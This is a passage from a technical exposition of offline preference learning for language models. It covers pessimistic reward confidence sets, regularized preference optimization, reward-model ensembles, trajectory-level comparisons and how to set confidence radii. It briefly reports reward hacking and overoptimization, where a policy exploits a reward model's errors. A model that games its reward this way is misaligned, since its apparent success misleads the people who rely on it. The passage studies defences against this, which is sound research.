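The proof first shows that the true reward function r\* is in the confidence set. For each bracket, it divides the probability that the upper limit gives the recorded choices by their probability under r\*. Averaged over the raters' choices, this ratio is at most (1 + 1/n)ⁿ, which is less than e. By Markov's inequality, the ratio exceeds a large number t with probability at most e/t. With t = 2e𝒩/δ, a union bound over the 𝒩 brackets shows that the probability that any function in the class has a log-likelihood more than log t above that of r\* is at most δ/2. Since log t is less than log(𝒩/δ) + 1.7, a slack of that size keeps r\* in the set with probability at least 1 − δ/2.

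A standard result on maximum likelihood then shows that, for every function in the set, the mean squared error of its predicted choice probabilities on pairs like those in the log is at most of order log(𝒩/δ)/n. Since the logistic curve has a slope of at least γ, the error in a reward gap is at most 1/γ times the error in the probability. The coverage coefficient converts the reward-gap error on logged pairs into an error in the comparator's advantage.

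The last step is the same as for pessimistic MLE. Since r\* is in the set, the learner loses at most the amount by which it underestimates the comparator's value. The proof never approximates the reward as linear in the weights, so it has no α₂ term.

The slack from the proof is conservative. For the 100 raters in the wine example, with δ = 0.05, it is 9.9 instead of 3, which lowers the bottom of the set from 0.46 to 0.05. With a hundred prompts the slack is about 985, and a single worst-case function can apply all of it to one prompt. Suppose that on each prompt, 73 of 100 raters preferred the new answer to the baseline's. A policy that changes only one answer then has a worst-case gap of −3 on that prompt, the lowest the class allows. For a policy that changes all hundred answers, the average worst-case gap is 0.05, because the slack has to be spread over all the prompts. FREEHAND would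 therefore choose to change all hundred answers rather than just one.

### Recovering the linear case

If rewards are linear, with feature vectors no longer than L and weight vectors no longer than B, Zhan and colleagues prove that log 𝒩 is at most of order d log(BLn). The general coverage coefficient, computed on the actual logged data, is no larger than the linear one. Theorem 1 therefore recovers the guarantee for pessimistic MLE, up to logarithmic factors. With BL = 1 and a million comparisons, the additional logarithm is about 14.

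FREEHAND's bound can also be smaller, because its γ depends on the actual range of rewards, whereas the ellipsoid's γ allows for gaps as large as 2LB. If LB is 2 but the company knows that no gap exceeds 2, the 1/γ² in the data requirement is about 35 times smaller for FREEHAND, which more than offsets the logarithm.

### From a constraint to a penalty

Step 3 is harder in practice with a neural network than with linear rewards, for which the minimum over the ellipsoid has a formula. Scoring one policy with a network means training a reward model to rate that policy as low as possible while still fitting the log, and gradient descent may not find the worst case. If it doesn't, the policy's lower bound is too high. The learner picks the policy with the highest bound, so it tends to pick one for which the search failed, and can therefore suffer from the same selection effect that misleads the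 greedy learner.

Zhan and colleagues call the problem computationally hard in general and suggest a Lagrangian relaxation, which replaces the limit on the loss with a charge for it. The learner chooses the policy that maximises

minimum over r of { E[ r(s,a) − r(s,b) ] + m n ℓ(r) }

where the multiplier m > 0 sets the price of fitting the log badly. Two networks can train against each other on this objective. In the reward step, the learner draws an answer from the current policy, another from the baseline and a record from the log. It adjusts the reward model to lower the first answer's reward, raise the second's and make the recorded choice more probable. In the policy step, it applies ordinary policy-gradient updates with the current reward model.

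The relaxation changes how pessimism treats different policies. Near its minimum, the loss is roughly quadratic. For linear rewards, the two versions then subtract these amounts from a policy's estimated advantage:

- constraint: √(2ζ/n) × κ(π)
- relaxation: κ(π)² / (2mn)

Here κ(π) is the linear coverage coefficient, computed with the slope-weighted matrix H. The constraint penalizes a policy in proportion to κ(π), and the relaxation in proportion to κ(π)². The table applies both penalties to the company's three candidates, reusing the earlier coefficients for simplicity.

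| Change from the baseline | Estimated advantage | κ | Constraint, 0.1κ | Relaxation, 0.01κ² | Relaxation, 0.002κ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 0.8 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Safer and shorter | 1.1 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Safer, mentions a cleaner in half the answers | 1.2 | 50 | −3.80 | −23.80 | −3.80 |

In the last column, m is five times as large, and the learner picks the policy that gives shorter answers. Its penalty for that policy is only 0.2, although the error could be as large as 1. The relaxed learner rejects the policy that mentions cleaners at both values of m in the table, but it would choose even that one if m were large enough, and nothing in the log indicates what m should be.

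Zhan and colleagues prove no guarantee for the relaxed version and don't test it. They cite good results from a similar relaxation in offline reinforcement learning from scored data.

### Adversarial fitting

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, proved a guarantee for a close relative. They divide the objective by mn, write η for 1/(mn) and add a KL penalty:

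maximum over π of minimum over r of { η ( E[ r(s,a) − r(s,b) ] − β KL(π‖π₀) ) + ℓ(r) }

Training fits the reward model to the log while also lowering the value it assigns to the policy. This produces low ratings where the log has no information, because they don't reduce the likelihood of the logged data there. Where the log is informative, a falsely low rating would reduce that likelihood too much.

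For rewards between 0 and R, their Theorem 5.3 sets β = 1/√n and makes η shrink at the same rate, apart from logarithms. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss in true reward against a comparator π is then at most

[ √6 (1 + e^R)² (C(π)² + 1) √log(𝒩/δ) + 4 KL(π‖π₀) ] / (4√n)

The coefficient appears squared, as the quadratic calculation suggests. If R = 1 and log(𝒩/δ) = 100, reducing the first term to 0.1 takes about 2.9 million comparisons when C(π) is 1 and about 485 million when it is 5. In FREEHAND's bound, the same increase in C(π) multiplies the data requirement by only 25. The coefficient is squared because η is chosen without knowing the comparator's coverage, and the chi-squared method's bound worsens similarly when its β isn't tuned.

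FREEHAND never does worse than the baseline if r\* is in its confidence set. The relaxed learner can do slightly worse, because the "+ 1" keeps its bound above zero even when the comparator is the baseline.

### How the worst case becomes a supervised loss

The two-sided objective still requires two networks, but Liu and colleagues reduce it to a single loss by swapping the order of the maximum and the minimum. If r comes first, the best policy for it is the closed form from DPO, with a regularised value of β log Z(s). The learner then only has to choose r to minimise

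η E[ β log Z(s) − r(s,b) ] + ℓ(r)

Now replace r with β log(π/π₀) + β log Z(s), as in DPO. Z(s) cancels in both terms. Leaving out a constant that doesn't depend on π, the result is

ηβ E over b∼baseline of [ −log π(b|s) ] + the DPO loss

The first term is the supervised fine-tuning loss, which trains a model to imitate texts. Liu and colleagues call the method regularized preference optimization (RPO). They use the preferred answers in the log as the baseline, so RPO adds to DPO a term that rewards reproducing answers that raters liked. Other developers had already combined the two losses, and the derivation gives a reason this can help.

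The added supervised term penalizes a policy for putting probability on answers that the DPO loss ignores. In the earlier example, two policies have equal DPO losses, but one mentions a cleaner half the time. Its supervised loss is higher by log 2, or 0.69, so the other policy has the lower RPO loss. Raising β in DPO wouldn't have this effect. Liu and colleagues point out that for each record, β changes only the size of the gradient, whereas the supervised term changes its direction.

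Imitation is a disadvantage when both answers in a pair are poor, because the learner copies the less poor one. In cases like Song and colleagues' example, where a log of mediocre answers is enough to identify a better answer outside it, the supervised term moves the policy toward the logged answers and away from the better one.

### When the swap fails

The order of the maximum and the minimum doesn't matter if the class of reward functions is compact and roughly convex. Liu and colleagues require that for any two reward functions and any weighted average of their objectives, a single function in the class has an objective at least as good as that average for every policy. Linear rewards meet this condition, but networks of a fixed size generally don't, because the average of two networks is usually a wider network.

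Huang and colleagues' four-response problem shows what can go wrong. Response 0 is safe, responses 1 and 2 are very rare, and two reward functions differ on which of the rare responses is excellent and which is worthless. When the log contains neither rare response, both functions fit the log equally well. With n = 10,000 and β = 0.05, the learner that chooses its policy first must account for both functions, so it almost always gives response 0 and loses about 0.00002 relative to that response.

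If the learner chooses the reward function before the policy, it must pick one of the two functions. Their objective values are equal, so it may pick the wrong one. The best policy for that function gives the worthless response 69% of the time and loses 0.34, as DPO does. Adding all weighted averages of the two functions to the class fixes this. The equal-weight average then minimizes the objective. It assigns both rare responses rewards no higher than that of response 0, and the learner again loses almost nothing.

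So the guarantee applies to RPO only if the class is rich enough to contain such compromises and training finds the global minimum. A large language model may come close to meeting the first condition, but we can't confirm this from the theorem.

### What the experiments test

Liu and colleagues trained each of two models of about 7 billion parameters, one based on Mistral and one on Gemma, separately with DPO and RPO, using the same shared settings. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' answers on held-out prompts and to score answers on two public benchmarks. MT-Bench rates answers from 1 to 10, and AlpacaEval 2.0 gives the percentage of wins against a version of GPT-4, adjusted here for length.

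| | Mistral, RPO | Mistral, DPO | Gemma, RPO | Gemma, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against the other method (%) | 56.0 | 44.0 | 54.0 | 46.0 |
| MT-Bench | 7.38 | 7.28 | 7.92 | 7.69 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled (%) | 23.28 | 21.15 | 15.51 | 15.36 |

RPO is ahead in every row, but by small margins. The head-to-head win rates come from 150 prompts per model, so their standard error is about 4 points and neither is clearly different from an even split.

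Liu and colleagues also report that the preferred answers kept a much higher probability during RPO training than during DPO training. They regard the fall in these probabilities under DPO as a sign of overoptimization. The higher probabilities under RPO are weak evidence that it prevents a loss of true reward, because its supervised term raises them whether or not it improves the policy.

Liu and colleagues chose η = 0.005 in these experiments by comparing results on held-out data, rather than taking it from the theorem. The Mistral model trained on preferences for about 60,000 prompts. With that many comparisons, R = 1, and reward functions counted by the bits in 7 billion weights, as above, the theorem's η would be about 400. That count of reward functions is surely far too high, but the gap is so wide that the experiments can test only the form of the objective, not its guarantee.

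The theory also extends to a new mix of prompts. If no kind of prompt is more than k times as common in use as in training, the bound on the loss against the optimal policy grows by at most a factor of k, because the loss against the best answer is never negative on any prompt. If tax questions make up 1% of the training prompts and 20% of the company's traffic, k is at least 20. Liu and colleagues checked this condition for the benchmarks by plotting prompt embeddings along their two main directions, and found that the benchmark prompts roughly overlapped with the training prompts. An overlap in 2 of 1,536 dimensions is only a rough indication that k is small.

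### One objective for optimism and pessimism

Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024) proposed a similar method in the same month in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*. They fit the reward by maximum likelihood with an added term for the value that a policy could reach under that reward. With a fixed log, the term favors reward functions under which this value is low, which makes the learner pessimistic. When the learner can collect new comparisons, the term has the opposite sign and favors high values, which leads the learner to try uncertain answers. The method then trains the policy directly, as DPO does. Cen and colleagues prove guarantees for both settings, at the same rates as for standard reinforcement learning.

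### Ensembles of reward models

A simpler approximation is to train several reward models on the same log with different random seeds and treat their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. The learner scores an answer by the lowest of the models' rewards, or by the mean of those rewards minus a multiple of their variance. It can then use this score as the reward in PPO or best-of-N sampling.

Coste and colleagues tested both scores in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). They used a much larger reward model in place of human raters, so they could measure the "true" reward of every policy. Both scores nearly eliminated overoptimization in best-of-N sampling. With PPO, the scores reduced it, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it. The results held when a quarter of the preference labels were wrong.

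An ensemble takes the worst case over only a handful of plausible reward functions, so the true reward may lie below the lowest of them. Suppose that five members make independent errors, each equally likely to be too high or too low. All five overrate a given answer with probability 1/32, so a policy that can choose among a thousand bad answers will find about 31 that every member overrates.

The minimum is also stricter than FREEHAND's in one respect, because the member that gives the lowest reward can differ from answer to answer, while FREEHAND has to use the same reward function for all of a policy's answers.

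It is easy to forget to subtract a baseline before taking the minimum across ensemble members. Comparisons don't determine the level of a reward, so one member might score blotting and bleach at 2 and 1, while another scores them at 0.5 and −1. The lowest scores, 0.5 and −1, both come from the second member, so the learner ignores the first entirely. Subtracting each member's score for bleach gives blotting an advantage of 1 under the first member and 1.5 under the second, and the minimum, 1, no longer depends on the level of either member's scores.

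Errors that all members share are harder to fix. If half the variance of a typical error comes from something the members share, such as the pretrained model they started from, their disagreement reflects only the other half. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and that both did better than a single reward model. Neither eliminated reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high estimated reward by exploiting the reward model's mistakes, because in some cases every member made the same mistake.

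## When whole trajectories are compared

So far, each comparison has been between two single answers to a prompt. Many tasks take several decisions, and a rater may only be able to judge their combined result. Suppose the company adds a service that guides customers through a stain treatment one step at a time. Raters watch recordings of two complete treatments and choose the one that went better. The learner has to work out from these choices which steps were good.

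### From rewards to returns

A treatment has H steps, where H is the horizon. At each step h, the service observes a state s_h, such as the present condition of the stain, and recommends an action a_h. The next state is random, with transition probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A trajectory τ is the complete sequence of states and actions. Its return r(τ) is usually the sum of a reward for each step:

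r(τ) = r₁(s₁,a₁) + … + r_H(s_H,a_H)

The Bradley–Terry model now applies to returns:

P(rater prefers τ₁ to τ₀) = σ( r(τ₁) − r(τ₀) )

One comparison therefore gives information only about the difference between the two total rewards. If the first treatment is better by 0.5 at one step and worse by 0.5 at another, raters will split evenly, just as they would between two identical treatments.

Longer trajectories also allow more lopsided comparisons. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, two returns can differ by as much as the horizon H. The factor 1/γ, which measures how little one can learn from the most lopsided comparison, is about 5 when H is 1 and about 22,000 when H is 10. Zhan and colleagues note that their bound can grow exponentially with H for this reason. It doesn't grow this way if the range of returns stays fixed as treatments get longer.

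Their FREEHAND algorithm also allows returns that are not sums of per-step rewards. For example, raters might dislike treatments that use the same product twice. The best second step then depends on the first, even if the carpet looks the same either way, so the algorithm searches over policies that can use the whole history. Its guarantee for single responses also holds for trajectories.

### Coverage per step and per trajectory

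There are two natural ways to measure how well a log covers a comparator policy π. Here μ is the logging policy, and d is the probability that a policy produces a given step or trajectory.

- The per-step coefficient C_step is the largest value of d^π(s,a at step h) / d^μ(s,a at step h), over all steps, states and actions.
- The per-trajectory coefficient C_traj is the largest value of d^π(τ) / d^μ(τ), over all trajectories.

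Suppose a treatment has ten steps with two possible actions each, the state never changes, and the logging policy flips a fair coin at every step. The comparator always takes the first action. It takes that action twice as often as the logging policy does, so C_step is 2. Each logged trajectory matches the comparator's at all ten steps with probability 1/2¹⁰, so C_traj is 1,024. Among 10,000 logged trajectories, about 5,000 contain the comparator's action at any given step, but only about 10 contain it at every step.

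Proposition 2 of Zhan and colleagues states the general form of this gap, in which the per-trajectory coefficient can be C^H when the per-step coefficient is C. The log in their proof never contains the comparator's trajectory, so C_traj is infinite rather than C^H. A logging policy that independently takes the comparator's action with probability 1/C at each step gives exactly C^H.

A large C_traj doesn't always make learning hard. FREEHAND's bound depends on the general coverage coefficient C(π), which is at most √C_traj, or 32 in the example. If returns are sums of per-step rewards, we can calculate C(π) exactly. With one feature per step, equal to 1 for the comparator's action and 0 for the other, the difference covariance Σ has ½ in every diagonal entry and zeros elsewhere. The comparator's average feature difference from the logging policy is ½ at every step, so C(π) is √(10 × ¼ × 2)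 = √5, or about 2.2. With this value, the bound requires about 1/200 as many comparisons as it would with √C_traj.

### A log that hides the best trajectory

That calculation relied on the coin flips being independent. Theorem 2 of Zhan and colleagues shows what can happen when they aren't, even if returns are sums. Only two steps matter in its hard problem. Suppose the customer rinses the stain twice, each time with cold or warm water, and the log contains only two kinds of treatment. Either each cold rinse is worth 1 and each warm rinse 0, or the reverse.

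| Treatment | Share of the log | Return if cold is right | Return if warm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, then warm | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Warm, then cold | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Cold, then cold | 0% | 2 | 0 |
| Warm, then warm | 0% | 0 | 2 |

Every logged treatment has a return of 1 under both hypotheses, so raters split evenly in every comparison, and no number of comparisons can show which kind of water is better. But C_step is only 2 under either hypothesis, because cold and warm water each appear in half the first rinses and half the second ones.

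Any policy's returns under the two hypotheses add up to 2, while the best possible return under each is 2. The policy's two losses therefore add up to 2, so every method loses at least 1 under one of the hypotheses, however long the log is. The published proof gives a weaker constant of ½. For C_step between 1 and 2, the unavoidable loss is at least of order C_step − 1.

Pessimism can't recover the missing return here, but it limits the loss. With the logging policy as the baseline, always using cold water has a lower confidence bound of −1, so a pessimistic learner sticks to treatments that return 1. A greedy learner might choose two cold rinses and lose 2.

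Theorem 3 shows that, once the log is long enough, every method loses at least order √((C − 1)/n) on some problem with C_traj at most C. The main construction is the earlier two-answer problem with trajectories as the answers, where the rarer trajectory makes up 1/C of the log.

Zhan and colleagues conclude that dependence on per-trajectory coverage is essential without additional assumptions. Theorem 3 alone is weaker evidence for this than it looks. In its construction, the rare trajectory uses one action throughout and the common one uses the other, so C_step and C_traj both equal C. The theorem shows that the rate in C_traj can't be improved across the class, but it doesn't separate the two kinds of coverage, as the cold-water problem does.

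### Why a forgetful logging policy helps

Later work identified conditions under which per-step coverage is enough. The central result is a lemma by Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*. Let f(τ) be the error in a trajectory's estimated return, which is a sum of errors at the individual steps. The lemma states that, up to logarithmic factors,

average of f(τ)² under π ≤ constant × H³ C_step × average of f(τ)² under μ

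This is surprising because errors at different steps can cancel. In the cold-water log, a learner that overrates each cold rinse by 1 and underrates each warm one by 1 has a total error of zero on every logged treatment, but an error of 2 on a treatment with two cold rinses.

The lemma rules this out by assuming that the logging policy is Markov, meaning that it chooses each action from the current state alone. Once we know the state at step h, what happened earlier gives no further information about what happens next. The errors before and after that point are then independent, so their variances add:

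variance of the total error = variance of the earlier part + variance of the later part

where each variance is taken given the state at step h. A small total error therefore requires both parts to be stable, because the later steps can't systematically undo errors made earlier. If the logging policy in the example chose each rinse by a separate coin flip, the total error would be 2, 0, 0 or −2 with equal probability. Its mean square would be 2, and raters' choices between two cold rinses and two warm ones would soon expose it.

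The rest of the argument works state by state. States where the earlier or later error varies a lot must be rare in the log. The comparator visits them at most C_step times as often, so they are also fairly rare on its path. Elsewhere, the error stays stable from one step to the next, and the proof joins the steps. Each step adds a term to the bound, whereas a ratio of whole-trajectory probabilities multiplies C_step by itself H times.

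Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, use a sharper version from Yuan and colleagues, in which the squared average error under π is at most H × C_step times the mean squared error in the log. This version also improves the guarantee for FREEHAND without changing the algorithm. Suppose returns are sums, and one Markov policy produced both trajectories in each pair and serves as the baseline. The difference between two independent errors has twice the variance of one, so

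C(π) ≤ √(H × C_step / 2)

For the ten coin flips, this gives √10, or about 3.2. The exact value was 2.2, and the per-trajectory bound was 32.

### How both sets of results can be true

The log in the cold-water problem comes from a different kind of behaviour than the logs in the positive results. A Markov policy that sees the same state before both rinses can't base its second choice on whether the first rinse was cold. However, two versions of the service could together produce the log if one always recommends cold then warm and the other always recommends warm then cold. Each version is Markov, but no single Markov policy would produce the pooled log.

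Adding the first rinse to the state would make the logged behaviour Markov, but "cold water after a cold rinse" would then be a separate state-action pair that the log never contains, so C_step would be infinite. Either way, the log fails one of the conditions. A company that pools data from several policies should check for this, because each individual step can appear often in the log while important combinations of steps are missing.

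Ren and Xie prove a guarantee for an algorithm called OPAC under four main conditions:

- The quantity to maximise is a sum of per-step rewards, and the true rewards belong to the class that the learner considers.
- A single Markov policy produced the trajectories.
- The log covers the steps of the comparator policy, so C_step is finite for that policy.
- The class of value functions can represent the true long-run values and is complete. Completeness means that if we take any value function in the class, average it over the next state and add a candidate reward, the result also belongs to the class.

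With a numerical score for each trajectory, OPAC's loss is at most of order H²√(C_step/n), up to logarithmic factors. The same paper proves that every method must lose order H²/√n on some problem with C_step at most 2, even if the transitions are deterministic. The data needed for a loss of ε therefore grows like H⁴/ε² in the worst case. When the log records every step's reward, the corresponding lower bound is H³/ε², so with ten steps, having only a single score per trajectory multiplies the worst-case data requirement by about ten.

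For comparisons, the dependence on H and C_step has the same leading form, multiplied by constants that depend on the comparison model over the range of possible returns. These constants may be large. Jia and colleagues prove a related bound, for rewards fitted by maximum likelihood, that contains the factor e^(2V), where V is the largest possible return. This factor is 7.4 at V = 1 and about 485 million at V = 10. So these results remove the exponential factor that comes from covering whole trajectories, but the bounds can still be very large when the compared trajectories have returns that are far apart.

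The sum is also essential. Ren and Xie consider a task in which the return is 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise. For C_step at most 2 and deterministic transitions, they prove that the expected loss is at least ¼(1 − n × 2^(1−H)) on some problem. Keeping the loss below 1/8 can therefore take at least 2^(H−2) labelled trajectories, which is 256 for ten steps and about 268 million for thirty. Almost every trajectory in such a log fails, and it is impossible to tell which step caused a failure, either from that failure alone or by comparing it with another.

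| Problem | Return is a sum | One Markov logging policy | C_step | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold and warm rinses, Zhan and colleagues | Yes | No | 2 | No amount is enough |
| Every step must succeed, Ren and Xie | No | Yes | At most 2 | Order 2^H |
| Guarantee for comparisons, Ren and Xie | Yes | Yes | C | Order H⁴C/ε², times the comparison constants |

Per-step coverage offers little advantage over per-trajectory coverage in ordinary text generation. If each action adds one token to the text, the state before the last token contains everything written so far. Jia and colleagues point out that the two kinds of coverage are then essentially the same. The advantage is larger in settings such as robotics, where many histories lead to the same physical state.

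Learning can still be hard when the learner can request new trajectories. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) constructs a two-step problem with known transitions and a reward that depends on d features through a generalised linear model. A learner that sees only the total reward needs a number of trials exponential in d, while one that sees each step's reward needs only about d²/ε². The paper's general upper bound implies that no single log could cover every policy's steps well in such a problem. A fixed log that covers the comparator well avoids the exponential search because it already contains the steps the comparator takes.

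### Pessimism about the reward model

A simple way to use these results is to turn the problem into ordinary offline reinforcement learning. Jia and colleagues describe the procedure for logs that give each trajectory's total reward:

1. Split the log in two.
2. Fit a per-step reward model to the first half.
3. Use the model to label every step in the second half.
4. Run any offline reinforcement learning algorithm on the labelled steps.

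The same approach works with comparisons if maximum likelihood replaces least squares in the second step. But because the last step treats estimated rewards as observed ones, the guarantee requires the log to cover every policy the algorithm might return, even if that algorithm is pessimistic.

In the cold-water log, a reward model that gives cold water 1 and warm water 0 fits the comparisons perfectly. After the model labels the log, thousands of records have a reward of 1 for cold water at the first rinse, and thousands more have a reward of 1 for cold water at the second. A penalty based on the number of records is tiny for both. The algorithm therefore combines the two cold rinses into a treatment with an apparent return of 2, although the true return may be 0.

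OPAC avoids this by choosing the reward model and the value function together, separately for each policy it evaluates. It repeats two steps:

1. **Evaluation.** Find the reward model and value function that make the current policy look worst relative to the logged actions. The objective includes a charge for fitting the raters' choices badly and another for values that are inconsistent with the rewards and the next state's values.
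2. **Improvement.** Raise the probability of actions with high estimated values.

For a policy that always uses cold water, the evaluation step can switch to the reward model that favours warm water without fitting the comparisons worse, which lowers the policy's estimated advantage to −1. After K rounds, OPAC picks one of its K policies at random for each new trajectory and follows it to the end. Like the adversarial fitting of reward models for single responses, OPAC penalises poor fit instead of using a strict confidence set.

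Practical methods often include only part of this pessimism. Tu and colleagues proposed in-dataset trajectory return regularization in 2024 for cases where overestimated rewards lead a policy to join steps from different trajectories too optimistically. The method combines action values learned from estimated rewards with a sequence model that favours behaviour from high-return trajectories in the log. It also combines several reward models. They report better benchmark results than earlier methods. Staying close to logged trajectories is a form of pessimism, but the method doesn't choose a policy by its lowest plausible return, so the guarantees for FREEHAND and OPAC don't apply to it.

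### When the transitions are unknown

The basic form of FREEHAND assumes that the learner knows the transition probabilities. This is reasonable for generated text, because adding a token has a known result. But the company doesn't know exactly how a wine stain responds to cold water, and a greedy planner would favour treatments whose effects it had overestimated.

Zhan and colleagues handle this with a second confidence set. For each step, the learner fits a transition model by maximum likelihood, using both trajectories in every record, and keeps every model that fits the observed state changes nearly as well. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case advantage over the baseline, taking the worst case over all plausible rewards and transitions.

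Theorem 4 adds a term to the bound on the loss:

H × r_max × C_P × √( c log(H𝒩_P/δ) / n )

Here r_max is the largest possible return, 𝒩_P measures the size of the largest class of transition models, and c is a constant. The coefficient C_P compares errors in predicting the next state along the comparator's path with the same kind of errors on the logged data. The factor H appears because these errors add up over the steps. If each predicted next-state distribution is off by a total of 0.01, the error in a ten-step policy's value can be as large as 0.1 × r_max.

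C_P never exceeds a per-step density ratio, even if returns depend on the whole trajectory. The log records the state after every action, so the learner can estimate each transition separately, but raters give only one judgment per pair of trajectories. Unrated recordings can therefore help estimate transitions, though they provide no direct information about rewards.

### Comparing single actions by their long-run value

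The company could also stop a recording at one state and ask which of two actions is better there. A sensible rater would consider the consequences for later steps as well as the immediate effect. The usual model uses Q\*(s,a), the expected return from that point on if the service takes action a now and acts optimally afterwards:

P(rater prefers a₁ to a₀ in state s) = σ( Q\*(s,a₁) − Q\*(s,a₀) )

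If we subtract the value of the best action in the state from both terms, their difference stays the same. Each term then becomes an advantage A\*(s,a), which is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other. The learner can estimate the advantage from the comparisons and then choose the action with the highest estimate in each state, without a transition model or a planner.

Pessimism is harder to apply here because it requires a low plausible value for each candidate policy, but the comparisons concern actions followed by optimal behaviour. A candidate may act badly later, so to value it, the learner has to add up its shortfalls over all the states it visits, including any missing from the log. Zhu and colleagues proved a guarantee for this kind of comparison with linear values, but they did not show that it holds when the log covers only one good policy.

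Zhan and colleagues instead use the greedy rule mentioned earlier, which relies on near-ties being rare. Their soft margin condition makes this precise. For each step and action, and for every α > 0, the gap between the optimal action's value and the other's must satisfy

P(0 < gap < α) ≤ (α/α₀)^β

where the probability is over the states that the optimal policy visits. The constants α₀ and β set how rare near-ties must be. If they are rare and the estimates are accurate, the greedy policy usually chooses an optimal action and stays on a path that the log covers. Near-ties are dangerous because a slightly worse action can lead to a state that the log doesn't cover, where the next mistake may be much larger.

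The table shows how the condition affects the bound in Theorem 5, with α₀ = 1 and logarithmic factors left out.

| β | Limit on the probability of a gap below 0.1 | Bound on the loss shrinks like | Data needed to cut the bound tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1/n^(1/3) | 1,000 times as much |
| 2 | 1% | 1/√n | 100 times as much |
| Infinite | 0% | 1/n | 10 times as much |

In the last row, every gap is at least α₀, except for exact ties. Chen and Tan's exponential rate for single-step problems with fixed gaps suggests that the 1/n bound is loose in this case.

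Comparing actions also reduces the problem of lopsided choices. In a ten-step treatment, two returns might differ by 10, while one bad step might lower the return by at most 1 if later steps can repair the damage. The factor 1/γ is then about 5 for action comparisons, instead of 22,000 for whole trajectories. Both guarantees require data in proportion to the square of this factor, so this difference alone makes the requirement about 19 million times smaller. But raters have to predict what would happen under optimal behaviour after each action, which may be much harder than judging two finished treatments.

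A learner that uses long-run values as rewards also has to avoid counting future rewards twice. Jia and colleagues prove that maximising the sum of any fixed policy's advantages gives the same best policy as maximising the true return. Maximising the sum of its Q-values can instead give a policy whose return is at least 1/3 below the best, because each Q-value already includes the rewards of later steps.

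## Setting the strength of pessimism and testing the result

Each pessimistic method has a setting that controls how cautious it is: the radius f of a confidence ellipsoid, the slack ζ of a set of reward functions, or the weight of a penalty. With too little caution, the learner behaves like the greedy one, and with too much, it never leaves the baseline. The theorems give values that are safe but usually far too cautious.

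### The radius from theory

In the four-response problem with one misleading comparison, the limits on features and weights (L = √2 and B = 2) allow two rewards to differ by up to 2LB, or about 5.7. This makes γ about 0.0035. Zhu and colleagues don't give a value for the constant C, but with C = 1 and δ = 0.05, the radius is about 700/√n. It falls below the best response's true advantage of 0.1 only after about 50 million comparisons.

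An ordinary standard error for the same advantage is about 2/√n. Multiplying it by 1.645, for a one-sided error probability of 5%, gives a penalty that falls below 0.1 after about 1,100 comparisons. The lemma's penalty is larger mostly because of γ. The lemma treats every comparison as if the rewards differed by 5.7, but in nearly all the comparisons in this log they differ by 0.1. This makes the penalty 144 times larger. Covering all three directions at once increases it by a further factor of 1.5.

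### Smaller radii and what they assume

In large samples, the maximum likelihood estimate is approximately normal around the true weights. The standard error of a policy's estimated advantage is √(x̄ᵀ H⁻¹ x̄ / n), where H is the slope-weighted version of Σ. The lower confidence bound is the estimate minus a multiple of this error, and the right multiple depends on how many policies the learner chooses from. It is 1.645 for one policy fixed in advance and 2.13 for three policies. To cover every policy at once, it must be about 2.8 with three features and 33 with 1,000. A learner that searches thousands of policies with a multiple of 1.645 is likely to pick one whose bound is too high. The normal approximation is reliable only with plenty of records in every direction that matters.

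The bootstrap replaces the formula with repeated fitting. The usual version draws n records from the log with replacement, refits the reward and repeats this many times. A policy's lower bound is the 5th percentile of its estimated advantages across the refits. This can fail badly, because resampling never produces an outcome that the log doesn't contain. In the four-response problem with n = 10,000, about 63% of the resampled logs include the misleading comparison, always with the same result. The rest contain no information about the first weight. If the refit leaves that weight at zero, the lower bounds are 0.08 for response 1 and 0.07 for response 4, so the learner picks response 1 and loses 1.0.

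Redrawing the raters' choices works better. The learner keeps the logged pairs, draws a new winner for each from the fitted Bradley–Terry model, and refits. Because the original fitted weights generated these simulated choices, the learner can find the smallest radius around the refitted weights that contains the original ones 95% of the time. In the four-response problem, that radius is about 4.2/√n, whether the simulation starts from the true weights or from the misleading estimate. With this radius, the learner picks response 4 at n = 10,000, and the penalty falls below 0.1 after about 1,800 comparisons. The method relies heavily on the features and the Bradley–Terry model, because it uses them to generate the choices.

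A likelihood-ratio threshold sets the slack ζ for a confidence set of reward functions. In large samples, twice the difference in log-likelihood between the best-fitting and true reward functions approximately follows a chi-squared distribution. The slack is therefore half the square of the corresponding multiple above, or 1.35 for one policy and 3.9 for all policies with three features. For a neural network, it isn't clear how many features to count.

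The next table applies these methods to 100 raters who compared blotting with bleach.

| Method | Lower bound if 73 prefer blotting | Lower bound if all 100 do |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate minus 1.645 standard errors | 0.62 | No finite estimate |
| Bootstrap by resampling | 0.66 | No finite estimate |
| Likelihood ratio, ζ = 1.35 | 0.63 | 4.3 |
| Likelihood ratio, ζ = log(1/δ) = 3.0 | 0.46 | 3.5 |
| Slack from the proof for general reward classes, ζ = 9.9 | 0.05 | 2.3 |

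The first three methods nearly agree when raters are divided, but the chi-squared approximation is too optimistic when raters are unanimous. If the true gap is just below 4.3, there is a 26% chance that all 100 raters prefer blotting, in which case a bound of 4.3 is too high. With ζ = 3.0, the corresponding probability is 5%.

KL and chi-squared penalties have no error probability from which to calculate the penalty's weight. Developers can instead train a policy at each of several weights and keep the policy that does best on validation data. This assumes the validation data can be used to detect overrated answers.

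### Why held-out accuracy misses the problem

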